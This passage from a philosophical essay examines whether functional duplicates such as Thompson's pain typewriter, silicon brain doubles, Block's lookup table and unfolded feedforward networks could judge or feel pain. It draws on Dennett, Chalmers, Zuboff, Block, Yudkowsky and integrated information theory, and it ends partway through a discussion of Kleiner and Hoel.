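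**"Where does it hurt?"** People show where a pain is partly by pulling the injured part away and partly by saying where it is. Dennett quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who says that his foot is sore but nurses his hand, and doesn't mind rough handling of the foot. Anscombe says it would be hard to guess what he meant. The typewriter doesn't even name a location, because it prints "I am in pain" whatever the experimenter asks.

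Anna can conclude from "I am in pain" that somebody is in pain, that the pan is still hot, and that she should cancel her piano lesson. The pain also makes it harder for her to think, an effect that Dennett labels "noise" in his diagram of the pain system. According to Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The typewriter has no desires, and it does nothing with the sentence except print it.

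When Anna says "I", she means the person who is speaking, whose hand it is, and who will have to play the piano. On the typewriter's page, the word might refer to the machine, to Anna, or to the body with a machine in its skull. Nothing about the machine determines which, because it would print the same letters in another skull or on a shelf. An engineer could decide that "I" refers to the typewriter, but that meaning would come from the engineer rather than the machine.

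The trouble with the typewriter is that its sentence doesn't affect what the machine does next, not that it deals only in text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe artificial agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The agents' memories and goals are English sentences in a file. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A language model turned that goal into plans, and the agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The typewriter is simpler even than Block's Coke machine, which changes state when somebody inserts a nickel.

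An engineer could repair these failures one at a time, adding a heat sensor, then a record of where the damage is, then something that competes with other goals for control of the body. Dennett's essay on pain works through this kind of design in detail. His flow chart has nerve endings that detect damage, a gate that can block their signals, a filter for attention, and boxes for belief, desire and reasoning. An IBM typewriter serves as the "speech" element of his robot, and a control system determines what it types. Thompson's machine has the typewriter but no control system. If one were added, it would no longer be obvious that the machine judges nothing, although a machine might also give all the right answers for the wrong reasons.

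### Is it circular to exclude the typewriter?

Thompson's charge of circularity conflates the claim that organisation matters to judgement with the claim that it matters to pain. The functionalist needs only the first claim to exclude the typewriter. A typewriter that prints "It is raining" in all weathers doesn't believe that it is raining, because its output doesn't depend on the weather and doesn't affect whether anyone takes an umbrella. This explanation doesn't require a theory of pain. The same reasons apply to the pain typewriter, so the functionalist can say that it never made the judgement from which the argument starts.

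People who hold the biological view also agree with functionalists that the typewriter's organisation disqualifies it from being in pain, because they think pain requires both the right organisation and the right material. They disagree with functionalists about whether the right organisation would be enough without neurons. Excluding the typewriter therefore doesn't assume anything they deny, but counting the chips as a case of pain assumes that neurons aren't needed.

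Many theories of belief support the claim that organisation is enough for *judgement*. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey these theories to apply them to AI systems, but their survey is just as useful here.

- *Dispositionalists* such as Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus take a belief to be a pattern of dispositions to act. The double has all of Anna's dispositions, and the typewriter has almost none.
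- *Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Dennett take a system to have beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational believer. Dennett requires this to explain the behaviour better than treating the system as a mere artefact would. For the typewriter, the artefact explanation is complete.
- *Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor require internal states that have meanings and causal powers and that behave roughly as common sense expects beliefs to behave. The typewriter may contain a sentence of sorts, but common sense about beliefs is not true of it.
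- *Psychofunctionalists* take the roles of beliefs from the scientific theory of human thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an artificial agent might fail this test because its inner workings differ so much from a human's. The silicon double should pass, because it copies a human brain neuron by neuron.

Schwitzgebel estimated in 2011 that most philosophers of mind are representationalists about belief. None of the theories on the list requires a believer to be conscious or to have neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is right, because if intelligent aliens contacted us, we could plausibly learn that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

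### Critics who deny that the chips judge

Schwitzgebel's own theory of belief is an exception. He takes a belief to be a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a creature with only part of the cluster is a borderline believer. If the double had no experiences, it would be a borderline case of believing it is in pain, because it would still act and reason exactly as Anna does. The typewriter would have too few of these dispositions to be even a borderline case.

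*The Mental Lives of Zombies* defends a stricter view, on which a judgement is a conscious episode and what it is like to have that episode determines what is judged, for example that it is raining. A belief is a disposition to make such judgements. Zombies, in the philosophers' sense, match conscious people in their organisation or behaviour but have no experiences, so on this view they have no beliefs, however sensibly they talk. If the silicon double is a zombie, line 3 of the argument is false.

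That paper mainly argues against the view that functionalism fails for consciousness but works for belief, which Block recommends and the paper calls the "containment response". It argues that philosophers originally defined belief by behaviour because they thought observers had to be able to check a claim for it to be meaningful, and because they hoped to avoid the problems that consciousness raises. Someone who already accepts those problems for pain can't use that hope to justify defining belief by behaviour. She needs another reason to count dispositions to act, but not dispositions to have conscious thoughts, as part of belief.

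The paper also borrows Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They are deeply interested in the local weather but can't do anything, and aren't even disposed to. Strawson says that they have beliefs about the weather, which seems right. But a functionalist can point out that weather causes their beliefs and that one belief can lead to another. The example suggests that belief doesn't require behaviour, but it doesn't show that belief requires experience.

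Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of the aliens is one answer to the question of motive. If we would credit the aliens with beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious, then we rely on something other than consciousness to decide who believes what. A defender of the stricter view could reply that we would be assuming, without noticing, that the aliens were conscious. I don't see how thinking more about the aliens could settle this, and the dispute may be partly about the meaning of a word, a possibility that *The Mental Lives of Zombies* raises.

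### From judging to hurting

The critic could grant that the double judges, in the sense that it has a state with the causal role of the belief. The functionalist would still have to defend line 5, the step from "same judgement" to "same pain", and excluding the typewriter doesn't help her do that. If judgement is purely a matter of causal role, she can easily show that the double judges, but a critic can reasonably ask why a state with that role should guarantee that anything hurts. If a judgement about pain has to involve experience, the step to pain is easier, but the critic won't grant that the double makes the judgement.

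The second difficulty is clearest on the account in Chalmers's *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), which distinguishes several ways of thinking about one's own experience. A woman looking at a tomato can think of her experience as the kind that red things typically cause in her, or as "this quality", whatever it may be. She can also think of it in terms of what it is like. Chalmers illustrates the difference with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour processing but has only seen in black and white. When Mary first sees red, she learns that red things cause experiences of a particular character. This is a real discovery, so it must involve a concept that she didn't have before.

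The same distinction applies to pain. A double that had never felt anything could still believe that it was in the state that burns typically cause in it, but it would lack the concept that Anna acquired by being hurt. If Anna's judgement uses that concept, line 3 faces the difficulty that Vacchablogga raised about Joe, because whether the double makes the same judgement depends on whether it has ever felt pain. Chalmers's account depends on the claim that no physical or functional definition captures what an experience is like. Many functionalists reject this claim, so they need not accept that Anna's judgement contains anything missing from the double's.

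In *Robot Pain*, Mandik gives a version of the chip argument in which a person can gradually turn into a robot while it continues to seem to her that she is in pain. To conclude that she really is in pain, he adds a premise that philosophers call incorrigibility, which holds that if it seems to someone that she is in pain, she is. Mandik thinks the gradual operation matters because readers can imagine going through it themselves. They can't do the same with the typewriter. A brain that turned into a typewriter piece by piece would lose one ability after another, and long before the end it would be hard to say that there was still anyone to whom anything seemed to be the case.

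Mandik supports incorrigibility with David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, according to which a pain is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. On Rosenthal's own interpretation, someone who has the thought but no underlying pain state still counts as consciously in pain, although the pain she is thinking about is "notional". On a rival interpretation, a conscious pain requires both the thought and the pain, which would make incorrigibility false.

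This defence of line 5 isn't circular. A person could accept functionalism about thoughts without accepting Rosenthal's theory that conscious pain consists in a thought, or the reverse. Together they imply that the double is in pain. But a critic who suspects that the double has all the right thoughts and feels nothing will reject Rosenthal's theory for that reason, and Mandik acknowledges that his brief defence falls far short of showing that the argument is sound. So the functionalist can exclude the typewriter without begging the question, but still has to give the critic a reason to think that the double is in pain.

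### "The same process"

A commenter on Thompson's essay gave an argument that doesn't depend on what counts as a judgement. If a computer simulates someone's brain, the commenter wrote, the same process makes both the simulation and the person talk about their pain. A completely different process produces the typewriter's words, so there is no reason to think the same experience lies behind them.

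This improves on the argument from judgement because it takes into account where the words come from. It also fits how people ordinarily treat evidence. A recording of a patient's groan isn't evidence of pain in the way the groan itself is, because something other than the patient produces the sound.

The weakness is that whether two processes are the "same" depends on how they are described. The process in the simulation matches the one in the brain if both are described as patterns of signals. They have little in common if they are described chemically, since one involves ions crossing cell membranes and the other involves current in transistors. If the description is as loose as "a mechanism that produces complaints", even the typewriter contains the same process as Anna. The reader has chosen a description that the simulation's process shares with the brain's and the typewriter's does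 not, and a critic will ask why that description is the one that matters to pain.

Someone on the other side can also appeal to "the same reason". In the comments on *Steelmanning the Chinese Room Argument*, its author, cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, says that other people are biologically similar to him, so they probably call themselves conscious for the same reason he does. He says he has less reason to believe a program that behaves like a human but works quite differently. By "the same reason" he seems to mean a biological similarity, whereas Thompson's reader meant one that a computer could share.

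*Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (Bishop, 2009) develops an argument of Hilary Putnam's against the view that a computer has conscious states purely because it carries out certain computations. Putnam argued that an observer with enough freedom to match physical states to computational ones can find almost any computation in almost any object, which would make the choice of description arbitrary. The requirement that ruled out Block's bucket of water limits this freedom, because a system must also be one that *would have* responded correctly to other inputs. A brain and a faithful simulation both meet that requirement, and the typewriter doesn't. The brain and the simulation therefore share a real process, but it is a further claim that sharing it is enough for pain.

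The functionalist can try to support that claim by asking which changes would alter what Anna says. Replacing her neurons with chips that passed on the same signals would not alter her complaints, but cutting the connection between injury and complaint would. On this test, the organisation of her brain explains her complaints better than its chemistry does. Thompson disagrees, because he holds that the functional state adds no causal power to the physical state that produces it.

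A critic can accept the functionalist's explanation of Anna's *words* and still maintain that the hurting depends on her neurons. On that view, Anna's double complains just as she does although nothing hurts it, so the part of pain that depends on neurons makes no difference to what anyone says about pain. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary belief that people complain because they hurt. That difficulty is a better argument against the biological view than the bare claim that the two processes are the same, though it isn't a contradiction.

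### What the biological view has to explain

The same commenter thinks that Thompson's objection proves too much. If a functionalist can't assume that organisation matters more than material, it is unclear why anyone may assume that being made of neurons matters more than being made of exactly *these* atoms. Every person Anna meets has different atoms from hers and a somewhat differently wired brain, and she has never felt anyone else's pain. A critic who accepts that other people feel pain, but not that the chips do, has also chosen a level of description. Defending that choice by saying "the chips aren't neurons" is as circular as a functionalist defending theirs by saying "the typewriter has the wrong organisation".

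Dennett says that a clone of the sceptic would presumably feel pain, and so would a manufactured duplicate with the same biochemistry. He then asks what difference other materials could make, and can think of only two replies. One is that inorganic materials could never achieve the same organisation, so a silicon double could not exist. The other is that the biochemistry is essential to pain even when the organisation is the same. He calls both replies implausible and "vitalistic", after the old belief that living things contain a special ingredient.

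That label isn't much of an argument, and Dennett himself gives a better case for the biological view a page earlier. Some concepts depend on origin. A liquid that chemists and connoisseurs couldn't tell from Château Latour still wouldn't be Château Latour if it came from somewhere else, whereas vodka can come from almost anywhere. Dennett thinks the ordinary concept of pain is partly like that of the wine, since people associate pain with soft flesh, the struggle to survive and the prospect of death. But he doubts that the sceptic cares about this. The sceptic thinks that something happens in him that couldn't happen in a robot, whatever his own history and whatever anyone calls it.

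A critic who says that the silicon double feels nothing needs a reason to pick neurons as the factor that matters, just as the functionalist needs a reason to pick organisation. Thompson argues only that pointing at one's own pains leaves it unsettled whether "pain" covers the double, so he just needs to show that the functionalist's argument doesn't settle it. The typewriter has neither neurons nor a brain's organisation, so both views imply that it feels nothing, and neither side can use it as evidence about which factor matters.

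### Pain as the belief that one is in pain

A shorter way to get from judgement to pain is to define pain as a judgement. If being in pain just *is* believing that one's experience is bad, and beliefs are functional states, then anything that shares Anna's functional organisation shares her pain. Thompson rejects this proposal as circular. He would be judging that he was having a bad experience in virtue of judging that he was having one, and the phrase "bad experience" would have no content.

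A substitution shows the problem. Write P for pain and B(P) for the belief that one is in pain. The proposal is that

P = B(P).

Replacing the P on the right with its own definition gives B(B(P)), then B(B(B(P))), and so on. This makes pain the belief that one has the belief that one has the belief, and however many times we substitute, we never find out what the belief is about.

Definitions that look circular can still be informative. In the introduction to *Brainstorms*, Dennett proposes that someone believes that snow is white if and only if an observer can predictively attribute to her the belief that snow is white. He admits that this looks "blatantly circular", but replies that it becomes informative once there is a systematic way of making such attributions. Lewis deals with the problem differently, by replacing all the mental words with variables at once. If we know only that *x*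 = *y*, both numbers could be anything, but adding *x* + *y* = 10 fixes each of them at 5. Similarly, "pain causes the belief that one is in pain" is not very informative by itself, but becomes more so when combined with the facts that burns cause pain and that pain causes people to pull away.

This repair gives up the original proposal. It defines pain as a state with many causes and effects, including burns and withdrawal, and the belief that one is in pain is only one of them. It also gives a critic no reason to think that a state with those causes and effects must hurt.

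Dennett raises a further difficulty for identifying pain with the belief that one is in pain. Two popular claims are that anyone who believes she is in pain is in pain, and that pain is always awful. Together they imply that anyone who believes she is in pain is undergoing something awful. Yet patients on morphine often say that their pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. One could insist that these patients don't really believe they are in pain, because anyone who understood the word would know that pain is awful. But then nobody could be sure of her own pain without first checking that her apparent belief was genuine. Dennett gives up the claim that beliefs about one's own pain are always true. He is also willing to credit machines with beliefs, so he is a functionalist about belief who rejects the premise on which Mandik's argument depends.

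Thompson then tries defining a bad experience as one he doesn't want to have. This becomes circular again if he says he doesn't want it because it hurts, since not wanting it was supposed to explain what hurting is. Either he has a brute preference against the state, in which case the feeling of pain is an illusion, or something about the state makes him not want it, in which case he must again ask whether that something is functional or physical.

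The idea of a brute preference has more support than Thompson suggests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that most philosophers of wellbeing explain the pleasantness of a sensation by its owner's attitude to it. A hot bath, chocolate cake and a finished crossword don't seem to share a single feeling, but people want all three. On the corresponding view of pain, a burning sensation is unpleasant because Anna wants it to stop, and her desire need not be explained by any further badness in the sensation. Others, such as Shelly Kagan, think that pleasantness is an aspect of the experience itself, as loudness is an aspect of sounds. If the attitude theorists are right, the awfulness of pain comes from a desire, and a functionalist about desire can say that the double has that desire. But Anna's desire is about a sensation, and it is still disputed whether the double has one.

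## A lookup table that gives every answer the person would have given

The typewriter prints the same sentence whatever happens, so it is easy to deny that it judges anything. A lookup table can vary its output, because it is a stored list that pairs every possible history of inputs with an output. A table for Anna would contain whatever she would have said or done after each history. One argument for functionalism extends to such a table unless there is a reason to limit it earlier.

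### Zuboff's gadget

In *What Is a Mind?*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines replacing a chunk of someone's brain with a gadget of wires and transistors that has the same effects on the rest of the brain. The parts responsible for speech, movement and thought receive the same signals as before, so the person speaks, acts and thinks as she would have done. Zuboff finds it absurd that her experience could change when nothing she says or thinks about it could change. He concludes that the gadget preserves her experience, whatever the gadget is made of.

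In Zuboff's main example, a surgeon secretly replaces the left half of a patient's visual cortex, which processes the right side of the visual field. If the right side of a page now looked metallic, or vanished, the patient would still compare the two sides and find them alike. Similarly, suppose Anna burns both hands, and a gadget handles the signals from the left one. She will insist that both hands hurt equally, and can't come to think otherwise. Zuboff says the closest thing he knows to his argument is Gilbert Harman's 1973 discussion of replacing a pain centre.

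The same reasoning applies to any chunk of the brain, so Zuboff repeats it until gadgets have replaced the whole brain. This resembles Chalmers's series of operations, but Zuboff's conclusion is stronger. Chalmers argues for a law of nature, whereas Zuboff thinks that sameness of function *logically* guarantees sameness of experience, even if nobody could ever build the gadgets. A critic who distrusts Joe's judgement about his headache can distrust Anna's judgement about her left hand for the same reason.

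The argument also has its own difficulty, because it places no conditions on how the gadget works inside. Suppose the surgeons use one gadget and keep enlarging it. While it replaces only the visual cortex, the rest of Anna's brain still does her thinking. Once it replaces the regions she thinks with, its effects on the remaining tissue no longer guarantee that she thinks as before. When it fills her skull, the stipulation guarantees only that her body moves as before.

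Zuboff imagines a hollow shell that sends out random impulses which happen to be the right ones. He thinks a shell in place of the visual cortex would leave visual experience intact. A shell in place of one hemisphere would contribute no experience, though the other hemisphere would have the impression that all was well. He thinks a shell in place of the whole brain would have "no mind, only show".

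Zuboff's theory of experience explains why the location matters. In *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, he separates the brain areas that process a stimulus from those that make a person ready to respond to it, and holds that this readiness gives the experience its character. He argues elsewhere that a feeling couldn't be a pain in his right hand if he was set in every way to respond to it as a tickle on his left foot. On this theory, the processing areas matter only through their effects, but the response areas need to keep some of their own structure. Zuboff therefore replaces the response areas one neuron at a time and requires the replacements to preserve the "nature and boundaries" of the brain's functions. This rules out a shell that replaces the whole brain. But he gives no independent way to find the boundaries. He also hesitates over a shell that replaces a single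 function, such as some aspect of movement, though he decides that experience could probably survive it.

### Block's machine

A stored list can produce the right behaviour without the luck that a shell needs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps using Block's Aunt Bertha as a model. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types its fourth. A tidier version arranges the conversations as a tree, with a branch for each thing the interrogator might say and one stored reply on each branch.

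This machine always has a sensible answer, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The cleverness belongs to the programmers.

Block was attacking a behaviourist account on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Critics of behaviourism had often relied on imaginary actors who feign pain perfectly without feeling it. That strategy seems to fail for intelligence, since anyone who could feign intelligence perfectly would apparently have to be intelligent. Block's machine is a counterexample, because it would feign intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

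The same method could control a whole body. Block argues that an intelligent creature could have senses that distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's *Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes "Blockhead", a double of a particular man with a chip in place of a brain. The chip lists how the man would respond to every possible sequence of light, pressure and other impacts on his body over 150 years.

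Anna's Blockhead would pass almost every trial that the typewriter failed. Even aspirin would seem to work, because weaker nerve signals from its hand would lead the device to a different entry and a milder complaint. Morphine might expose the device, which has no brain cells for the drug to act on, but that would test what is inside the skull.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the example refutes only "input-output functionalism", the view that a creature has a mind if something inside it connects inputs with outputs in the right way. A functionalist who also cares about the relations among internal states can agree with Block about the table. But she can't argue that the silicon double judges itself to be in pain because it would say the right thing in every situation, since the table would too. She has to say what about the double's inner workings makes the difference.

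### From four cells to 2,046 entries

Block's two-state Coke machine shows the difference on a small scale. Suppose an engineer builds a rival that records every coin it has received, finds that sequence in a stored table, and releases whatever the table lists. The table begins like this:

| Coins so far | Output after the last coin |
|---|---|
| Nickel | Nothing |
| Dime | A Coke |
| Nickel, nickel | A Coke |
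| Nickel, dime | A Coke and a nickel |
| Dime, nickel | Nothing |
| Dime, dime | A Coke |

There are two possible histories of one coin, four of two coins, and 1,024 of ten. A table for every history of up to ten coins therefore needs

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 entries.

The original machine needs four cells. For the first ten coins, no customer could tell the two machines apart. The rival's table has no entry for the eleventh, but the original keeps working until its parts wear out. Extending the table to twenty coins would take 2,097,150 entries.

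The machines are very different inside. In the original, a nickel, a dime followed by a nickel, and three nickels all lead to S2, and the response to the next coin depends only on that state. The rival has a separate entry for each of these three sequences. If the original's cell for a nickel in S2 broke, every customer who paid with two nickels would lose her drink. That cell corresponds to 341 entries in the rival's table, and damage to one of them would affect only a customer with that exact history of coins before her.

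Even so, we can find S1 and S2 in the rival if we put the coin histories that leave five cents unspent in one group and all the others in a second. For the first ten coins, the rival moves between these groups exactly as Block's machine table requires. Unlike the bucket of water, it would also have responded correctly if someone had inserted different coins. So the two machines share an organisation at the coarsest level of description, and differ only when the description is detailed enough to cover how each one keeps track of the money.

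### How fine is fine enough?

This problem of grain, or level of detail, also affects claims about brains. Chalmers allows that a level coarser than neurons might be enough, as long as it determines what a system is disposed to do. But that requirement is weak. The two-state description determines everything the Coke machine is disposed to do, and the rival satisfies that description until its entries run out. A similar description of Anna would treat her brain as a single component, with a separate state for each complete set of dispositions she might have. Her lookup table would satisfy that description too. If that level of detail were enough, the table would be her functional duplicate, and by Chalmers's principle it would feel her burn.

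A description at the level of neurons excludes the lookup table. Chalmers's definition requires a separate physical part for each component, and nothing in the table corresponds to a particular neuron or affects other parts as that neuron did. But the functionalist needs a reason for choosing this level. If she chooses it only because it gives the answer she wants, her critic can choose a description at the level of molecules, which excludes the silicon chips as well.

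Requiring a mind to work like a human brain at the level of neurons would also be too strict, though Chalmers claims only that this similarity is sufficient. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for the same journals and make films that humans enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms from human ones. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

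Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give a reason for excluding the table without appealing to neurons. The content of a person's later thoughts depends on the content of her earlier ones. Suppose Anna burns her hand on Monday and keeps away from the stove on Tuesday because she remembers the burn. In the table, Tuesday's entry existed before Monday, and the burn only helped to select it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another page for the sauce. The duck recipe determines which page she turns to, but it had no influence on what is written there.

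They support this standard with ordinary cases. A person who asks an expert about every move may play good chess, but she doesn't understand the game. So, as with the typewriter, a functionalist doesn't have to assume her theory of pain to deny that the table judges. The standard would also count Block's Martians as thinking, provided that their thoughts depended on one another in the right way. But it applies only to thinking, and leaves open whether pain requires the same level of detail or a finer one.

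McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that a table differs in principle from a thinker. Compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run, often "unroll" a loop by writing out its repeated steps one after another. Unrolling the Coke machine's routine for ten coins, with a separate branch for each possible coin, would produce the 2,046 entries. McDermott shows that the same kind of change, applied repeatedly, could turn a program that models Aunt Bertha for an hour into a lookup table. He finds no plausible step at which the program would lose its beliefs, so he concludes that if the model has them, the table does too.

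He adds that comparing the table to a person who looks up square roots is misleading, because it treats the part of the computer that does the searching as the thinker, when the proper candidate is the whole system. This is a fair criticism of some of the examples that make the table look stupid.

McDermott's main argument is weaker. The lack of a plausible stopping point doesn't show that nothing is lost, just as the lack of one when removing grains from a heap of sand doesn't show that a single grain is a heap. Each change preserves the program's outputs, but he and Block disagree about whether anything else matters. Chalmers had a separate reason to reject the middle of his series, which was that Joe would judge as before and be wrong. McDermott can't use that reasoning, because each of his steps changes the organisation that was supposed to keep Joe's judgements the same. He also sets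 felt experience aside and claims only that a model of Aunt Bertha could have her other mental states. If he were right, the table would judge that it was in pain, but whether it felt pain would still be an open question.

### Where the words came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (GLUT stands for "Giant Lookup Table"), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks who or what produced the table. A list that size would match what a person would say in every situation only by an extraordinary coincidence, so something must explain the match. The obvious explanation is that somebody took a detailed specification of a human brain and computed its response to every possible history. Yudkowsky thinks this would have created enormous numbers of people, "some of them in extreme pain". In his view, the table contains statements about consciousness because those people were conscious. He compares it to a cellphone,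 which isn't conscious but can transmit what the person at the other end says about consciousness.

On this account, Anna's table outputs a complaint about the hot pan because a simulated Anna once touched a hot pan and complained. The jacktlab typewriter's words have a much simpler history. Its maker chose the sentence it prints. She presumably knew what "pain" meant because she had been hurt before, but she needn't have been in pain when she chose the sentence, and none of its printings can be traced to a particular pain.

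This explains why the words of either device are poor evidence that the device itself is in pain. It doesn't support functionalism, because Yudkowsky assumes that the computed people are conscious. Someone who holds the biological view would trace the words back past the computation to the living woman whose brain supplied the specification. They could say the same of the silicon double, which complains as it does because engineers copied the brain of someone who could feel pain.

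The functionalist can use Block's distinction between replies that programmers thought of in advance and replies that a machine works out itself. If the table makes a pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Parents and engineers, however, can produce a thinker without producing its thoughts in advance, and Block says that its intelligence is then its own. Likewise, nobody worked out the double's complaint about today's burn in advance; its chips are working it out now. That makes the complaint the double's own, unlike the replies in the table, although a critic can still deny that the double hurts.

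The table doesn't have a mind just because its words came from one in the past. Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, but notes that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. If Anna telephones to say that she has burnt her hand, a friend can send help, but nobody can help the simulated people whose complaints fill the table, because their pain ended before anyone switched the machine on.

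McDermott doubts that the delay matters when human beings write the entries. He imagines a huge crowd of actors who each prepare a reply to one of the remarks an interrogator might make next. They then prepare replies two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the entire tree of possible conversations. At the start, the interrogator is plainly talking to the actors, and McDermott finds no length of delay at which this stops. He therefore disqualifies any table that actors have recorded. His argument again relies on the lack of a sharp boundary, and even if he is right, the thoughts and feelings belong to the actors.

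A random process might also fill in the table and happen to produce exactly Anna's entries. Yudkowsky first responds that the match then comes from the philosopher who stipulates it, and who has to imagine what a person would say. But he says that a table that really did arise by pure chance "wouldn't be conscious", because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block likewise holds that a table produced by a "cosmic accident" would be no more intelligent than one written by programmers, since its processing would be just as simple.

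The chance table and the computed table have the same entries and work in the same way. If neither is conscious, that must be because of how they work, since their origins differ. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a good explanation of why the computed table produces statements about pain, but it can't settle whether a table feels pain.

### A table too large to exist

Nobody could build any of these tables for a real person. Yudkowsky calculates that a table covering conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of only 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. McDermott allows a larger vocabulary and remarks of up to 500 characters, and roughly estimates that an interrogator could make about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks in a single turn. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres).

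In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long such a machine could sustain a conversation in the physical world, given how much information space and time can store and transmit. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds at most. Shieber uses this to defend behavioural tests. If a machine in Anna's place answered sensibly all afternoon, an observer could conclude from its behaviour alone that it wasn't a lookup table.

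Block had already replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett suggested amending the claim to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Block objected that this would concede his main point, since the new definition puts a condition on internal processing. He also called the amendment ad hoc, because a new counterexample might require another one. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's requirement that later thoughts depend on earlier ones is less open to the charge of being ad hoc, since people already rely on something like it when they judge whether a chess player understands the game.

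How much the table's size matters depends on what the functionalist claims. Chalmers's principle concerns the actual laws of nature, so a table that those laws forbid can't be a counterexample to it, even if the table fits his wording about grain. Zuboff claims a logical guarantee and says it doesn't matter whether anyone could make the replacements, so he can't dismiss the table as too large. He has to rely on his requirement about the boundaries of functions to exclude it.

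The objection about size also applies only to machines that store every answer. A much smaller machine might work out Anna's answers by a method quite unlike her brain's, and Shieber's calculation gives no reason to think it would or wouldn't feel pain.

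## Networks with the same reports and different internal structure

Since 2019, neuroscientists have argued about networks that would respond just as a brain does but are wired differently, because some of their theories tie consciousness to the brain's wiring. According to recurrent processing theory, a person consciously sees something only when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory also requires feedback. Its measure of consciousness, Φ, is always zero in a feedforward network, where signals pass from input to output without looping back.

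### Unfolding a network

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that no experiment could support theories of this kind. They start from the mathematical fact that a large enough feedforward network can approximate any input-output function as closely as anyone likes. So any network with feedback has a feedforward counterpart, usually with many more neurons, that responds to the same inputs with the same outputs. They call this replacement "unfolding". The argument has four premises:

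1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately depend on people's reports.
2. Every network with feedback has a feedforward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't treat internal workings as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

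If the feedforward counterpart is conscious, any theory that says consciousness requires feedback is false. If the theory's defenders insist that the counterpart isn't conscious, no experiment could confirm their claim, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

In Doerig and colleagues' main example, surgeons replace the sound-processing areas of a patient's brain with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. She still says that she enjoys the sound of the rain. Zuboff used a similar operation to argue that experience would survive. Doerig and colleagues conclude instead that nothing the patient says or does could confirm a theory's prediction that her hearing has changed. They also describe the reverse case, in which an engineer inserts a circuit with plenty of feedback and then cancels its effect on the output. This network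 could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it was smelling ham.

Supporters of that theory accept the mathematics. *Consciousness* (2014) describes a feedforward system that behaves just like a person as a "perfect" zombie. Doerig and colleagues reply that only someone who already believes the theory has a reason to think so. Thompson makes much the same objection to excluding the typewriter. The objection is a little unfair to the theory's supporters, who start from the claim that experience is a unified whole and infer that its physical basis must be unified too. A person could find that argument persuasive before forming any opinion about feedforward networks, although no experiment on reports would have given her a reason to believe it.

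### Two tollbooths

In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two small circuits to control a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters. Each circuit has three bits of memory, but they record the number of quarters received in different ways.

| Quarters since the barrier last rose | With feedback | Without feedback |
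|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The eighth quarter returns both circuits to 000, which raises the barrier.

In the right-hand column, the first bit flips with every coin, the second flips if the first was 1, and the third flips if the first two were both 1, so each bit depends only on itself and the bits to its left. In the middle column, the first and third bits affect each other. The states 101 and 100 differ only in the third bit, but the next coin leaves the first bit at 1 in one case and changes it to 0 in the other. The states 010 and 110 differ only in the first bit, but the next coin changes the third bit to 1 only from 010.

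Hanson and Walker calculated that Φ is above zero in every state of the circuit with feedback and zero in every state of the circuit without it. Drivers would never notice if someone swapped the two circuits. Both have the same amount of memory, so a defender of the theory can't appeal to the extra size that unfolding usually requires. Φ also depends on more than feedback. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems that count eight coins, and two of these systems have Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64.

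### Inferring an experience and predicting one

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the problem to almost any theory of consciousness. They divide the data from an experiment into reports, such as words or button presses, and internal data, such as brain scans. Two functions turn these data into experiences:

- *inf* takes the reports and gives the experience that an experimenter would infer from them;
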